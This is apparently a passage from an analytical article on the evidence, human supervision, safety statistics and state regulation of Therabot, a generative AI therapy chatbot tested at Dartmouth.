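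But the study had no control group, and many people with depression would have improved over a year without Ash. Its effect sizes measure change from participants' own starting scores, so they aren't comparable with Therabot's 0.9, which is a difference between groups. The study also excluded anyone who left before completing a follow-up. Despite the large average improvement, the researchers classified 57% of participants as non-responders. Some of them work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of a control group limits what they can conclude about whether Ash caused the improvement.

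### The wait for a second trial

In an October 2026 review, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, Jake Linardon called the Therabot result encouraging but wrote that the field still needs independent replication, evidence of lasting improvement, clinically relevant samples and active comparison groups. The Therabot researchers have asked for much of this themselves. Linardon's main addition is that someone other than the developers should test whether the result holds up.

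Dartmouth wrote in July 2026 that the team had several more Therabot trials nearly finished or about to start, each in a different kind of clinical setting. Trials in clinics could reach people who would never answer an ad for AI therapy. However, Dartmouth's article doesn't give the size or length of any of these trials, or what the comparison groups receive. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the 2025 result.

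Jacobson has nonetheless spoken confidently about the evidence, telling the *New York Times* in November 2025 that "the evidence for its effectiveness is strong", according to the Geisel School of Medicine notice *Are A.I. Therapy Chatbots Safe to Use?* (2025). In July 2026, he wrote in *Science* that the treatment could bring a "regime change in the field", as quoted in Geisel's *The Therabot Will See You Now*. "Strong" fairly describes the evidence that volunteers did better with Therabot than on a waitlist over eight weeks, but it is too generous for the evidence on how large the benefit is, how long it lasts or how well it would apply to other patients.

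Independent replication will be hard without Dartmouth's help, because Therabot runs on servers the university controls and is available only in approved studies. Jacobson and Heinz have also co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot to market eventually. This gives them a financial reason to want good results, although they are also best placed to run the next trials.

The chatbot may also change between trials. Heinz told Valley News that such tools are built to keep changing, and that this makes them a poor fit for the Food and Drug Administration, which is used to products that stay the same. If a later trial uses a newer model, a good result would be evidence for that version but wouldn't strictly repeat the 2025 experiment. A poor result would be hard to interpret unless the researchers also tested the old version or could show that the new one was at least as good.

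## Human supervision in the trial and use without clinicians

People in the Therabot group had human supervision as well as an app, because staff at Dartmouth were watching their chats. Jacobson told MIT Technology Review that at the start of the trial he read all the incoming messages himself, which participants had consented to.

Trained staff read Therabot's replies only after they had been sent, and contacted participants to correct any they judged inappropriate. Users could also report errors, according to Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. Reviewing replies after they are sent can limit the damage from a bad one but can't prevent participants from reading it.

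Signs of a crisis got a faster response. The app flashed its emergency button, Therabot generated its own reply, and a member of the care team called or texted to assess the person and arrange more intensive care if needed. The chat stayed open even if the user ignored the button and didn't answer the phone. Jacobson told Hepburn he would "so much rather" people kept something they were already willing to use, because shutting down the conversation could end very badly. Keeping the chat open is reasonable when someone is also trying to reach the person by phone, but without the care team, a suicidal user would have only the chatbot and the emergency button.

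Olisaeloka and colleagues judged Therabot's human oversight the most rigorous among the chatbots they reviewed, and found that most of the other studies reported no human monitoring. For two other chatbots, Clare and Emohaa, moderators monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content.

### What the staff caught

Staff contacted participants 28 times, 15 times about safety and 13 times to correct a reply, such as one that gave medical advice. Based on the usage figures, about 100 people sent somewhat more than 25,000 messages in total. If each message got one reply, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000.

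The share of replies that fell short of good therapy was probably much higher. In the university's announcement, Jacobson said that more than 90% of responses from earlier versions of Therabot were consistent with best practice, which means that up to one in ten were not. The model may have improved a great deal before the trial, but it seems more likely that staff stepped in only when a reply could do harm and let clumsy ones pass.

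The 15 safety contacts don't show that Therabot caused crises. Many participants had depression, and some would have had suicidal thoughts anyway. People on the waitlist had no chats for staff to read, so the trial has no equivalent count for them.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a 2026 pilot study of a different CBT chatbot, reports that Heinz and colleagues "noted no adverse events". In clinical research, an adverse event is any unfavorable medical occurrence during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. Some of the situations behind the 15 contacts might meet that definition, so the phrase is best read as meaning that the team knew of no serious harm to participants. The number of adverse events found also depends on how closely researchers monitor for them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a systematic review in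 which only two of the many chatbot trials explicitly monitored adverse events, but adds that newer studies have begun to do better.

### What the supervision does to the results

The trial tested Therabot together with a team that monitored it. Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) asked readers whether this monitoring might have affected the results.

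The staff contacts probably had a modest effect on symptoms. If all 28 contacts went to different people and each lowered that person's PHQ-9 score by 5 points, the average reduction across 106 people would be 1.3 points, about a third of Therabot's 3.7-point advantage over the waitlist at week 8. Both assumptions are generous, and the true contribution is likely far smaller. Participants also read Therabot's replies before any human had checked them, so the replies they saw had not been edited by staff.

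Knowing that a clinical team was reading the conversations could have mattered more. Some people may have found it reassuring, or trusted the chatbot more because a university backed it. Others may have held back things they would have told a fully private app. The trial can't separate these influences from the chatbot's own effect, since everyone who used Therabot was also supervised.

The evidence on safety depends much more on the staff. If a suicidal participant came through the eight weeks unharmed, the phone call may have been the reason. A good safety record under these conditions reflects Therabot and its care team together, so it can't be assumed to apply to a version that people download and use alone.

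### The same rate with 100,000 users

The published counts of 28 interventions and 106 people work out to about 26 interventions per 100 users over the study. At that rate, 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions in eight weeks, or around 470 a day. One person may account for several interventions, so this doesn't mean that 26% of users needed help.

The rate could easily be different in public use. The trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, and a public app would have trouble keeping them out, but many people who download a wellness app are less ill than the trial's participants. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study of another supervised chatbot, reports that 8% of participants set off at least one automated alert and that none of the alerts met the threshold for a phone call. That sample excluded higher-risk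 users, and the monitoring workload with such users remains unknown, according to the paper.

False alarms add to the work because someone has to check them. Jacobson told Hepburn that the crisis model sometimes reacts to people who talk about death but have no intention of acting on it. Dartmouth also noted that use of Therabot rose at times such as the middle of the night, so the team would need a night shift.

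### Why 106 people can't rule out rare harm

Even a perfect record in a group this size is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose the chance that a user comes to severe harm, such as a suicide attempt that a bad reply encouraged, is p. The chance that n users all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

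Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 106 people with no such event, the upper bound is about 3/106, or 2.8%. The trial alone therefore doesn't rule out a rate of nearly three severe harms per 100 users, though nobody thinks the true rate is that high.

The trial would probably have missed a more realistic risk, such as severe harm to one user in 1,000. At that rate, there was a 90% chance that none of its 106 users would be severely harmed. Among 100,000 users, about 100 would be. Researchers would need about 3,000 users with no cases to lower the upper bound on the risk to one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to lower it to one in 10,000. Those users would also have to receive the level of supervision the developer planned for real use, because this trial's bound applies only to people supported by a care team.

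### What outside critics and the researchers say

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, told MIT Technology Review that the results were impressive but that the field was still far from a "greenlight" for widespread clinical use. The calculations above support his view.

Dominic Candido, the psychologist who worried that constant access could make people dependent, told Valley News that his own patients can reach him in an emergency "but not to ask a question", a limit he sets on purpose. He also has a legal and ethical duty to act in a patient's interest, and "the app doesn't really have that". Candido praised Therabot's grounding in CBT, so his concern here is about responsibility rather than the quality of its replies. In the trial, the research team took on much of that responsibility. If a company sold the chatbot without such a team, it's unclear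 who would take it on.

Candido also argued that a chatbot responds only to typed words and can't read behavior or emotional reactions. This is true of Therabot, but it doesn't show how often the missing information would change the treatment. That information matters most in a crisis, when a clinician may notice obvious distress in someone who says they are fine.

The researchers have been about as cautious as their critics about human supervision. In Dartmouth's announcement, Heinz said that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, because such an agent might meet a very wide range of high-risk situations. "Patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back," he said. He added that a study team has to be able to intervene, "possibly right away". Immediate intervention requires more than reading replies afterwards, and only the trial's crisis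 alerts were designed to allow it. According to The Mental Elf, the researchers also called in their paper for close human supervision while such systems are tested, partly because the inner workings of generative models are difficult or impossible to analyze.

When MIT Technology Review asked whether the results validated the growing industry of AI therapy sites, Jacobson answered "quite the opposite". He said most of those sites don't appear to train their models on evidence-based practice and probably have no team monitoring conversations. His own early failures help explain his concern about training. *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, his slides for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a first model that learned from peer-support forums and mimicked depressive talk instead of treating it. A second model learned from real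 psychotherapy transcripts, and experts rated less than 15% of its responses clinically appropriate. Training on dialogues written by experts raised the figure above 85%.

In July 2026, more than a year after the trial came out, Jacobson still said that safety and efficacy were "not well established" among the many newcomers to AI for mental health, according to Dartmouth.

### The argument from the shortage of therapists

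The researchers counter that human care can't reach most of the people who need it. "One of the things that doesn't scale well is humans," Jacobson told MPR News. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's podcast summary, *What Research Actually Shows About AI Therapy with Dr. Nick Jacobson*, he said that even the best-resourced places in the United States have about 35 providers per 100,000 people, while about one person in three has a mental health disorder in a given year. That leaves each provider with more than 900 people to treat.

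Estimates of the shortage vary widely. MPR News cited one clinician for every 340 people, about eight times as many as Jacobson's figure implies, presumably because the two counts include different professions. But access is poor by either estimate. In a 2025 American Psychological Association survey cited by Valley News, nearly half of psychologists had no openings for new patients.

Many people already confide in chatbots without a clinician's supervision. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) puts the number of users worldwide at 160 million, including an estimated 1.2 million a week who show explicit signs of suicidal intent. The best argument for allowing a lightly supervised Therabot is that a purpose-built chatbot with a crisis button could be safer than the general-purpose ones people would otherwise use, even if no one monitored its conversations. This is plausible, but nobody has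 tested it, and the trial's safety record can't confirm it because the trial was fully supervised.

### What the law allows

Legislators in the two states nearest to the project considered the question in 2026. The original version of New Hampshire's Senate Bill 640 would have let licensed professionals use AI to interact with clients if they reviewed "all such interactions in a timely manner" (New Hampshire General Court, *Bill Text*, 2026). The Therabot trial had used much the same kind of review.

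Jacobson testified against the bill. Citizens Count's *Should NH restrict the use of AI in mental health practice?* quotes him as saying that the review requirements made such tools impractical and would "turn scalable care back into unscalable care". He also argued that it would penalize responsible developers and clinicians without stopping teenagers from downloading AI models on their phones.

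If a reviewer spent 15 seconds on every exchange, checking the average Therabot user's 260 messages would take about 65 minutes over the study. Those users spent about six hours with the chatbot, so a clinician who reviewed conversations could cover between five and six times as many people as one who held them. This estimate leaves out night shifts and crisis calls. The gain would be real, but far smaller than with software that can take on another thousand patients at almost no cost. Jacobson is right that full review gives up much of the appeal of a chatbot. However, he got his result under full review, and he has a financial interest in looser rules. Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026) describes his work to license the technology for Therabot Labs, his company with Heinz.

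In his slides for the FDA, he recommends approving purpose-built chatbots that have training data reviewed by experts, several layers of safety testing, "human oversight and audit trail", and monitoring after release. He opposes outright bans, such as the one in Illinois, and rules that only a clinician may prescribe a chatbot. The slides don't specify how much human oversight would be enough, which is the main point in dispute.

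In March, the New Hampshire Senate passed a weaker version that required a licensed professional's involvement but dropped the duty to review everything. The House killed the bill on May 14, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *SB640-FN* (2026).

Vermont went further with H.816, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which took effect when the governor signed it on June 17. Companies may not offer mental health services to the public through AI unless a mental health professional provides them. Professionals may use AI tools that meet federal health privacy rules if they review and approve the services. Valley News describes this as review before the advice reaches the patient. If that reading is correct, checking replies afterwards, as the Therabot staff did, wouldn't be enough in ordinary practice.

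The act exempts studies that an institutional review board has approved, so Dartmouth can still test Therabot on Vermonters. It also counts peer support providers and some unlicensed psychotherapists as professionals, which could make review cheaper. But the act covers communication "intended to diagnose or treat", so it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot whose maker doesn't market it as therapy. This gives some support to Jacobson's complaint that regulation burdens the developers who are open about what they're building.

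FDA approval would not remove the need for a clinician in Vermont, because the act requires a professional to prescribe or recommend even an approved product. Heinz told Valley News in August 2026 that he doubted Therabot would ever win approval. As of that month, he couldn't say when, or whether, it would move beyond approved studies to the market. In his slides, Jacobson proposes that the FDA assess the organization behind a chatbot instead of each product. That would suit software that changes every few months, but it would also let a new model reach patients based on a trial of an older one. Candido wants the FDA involved regardless.
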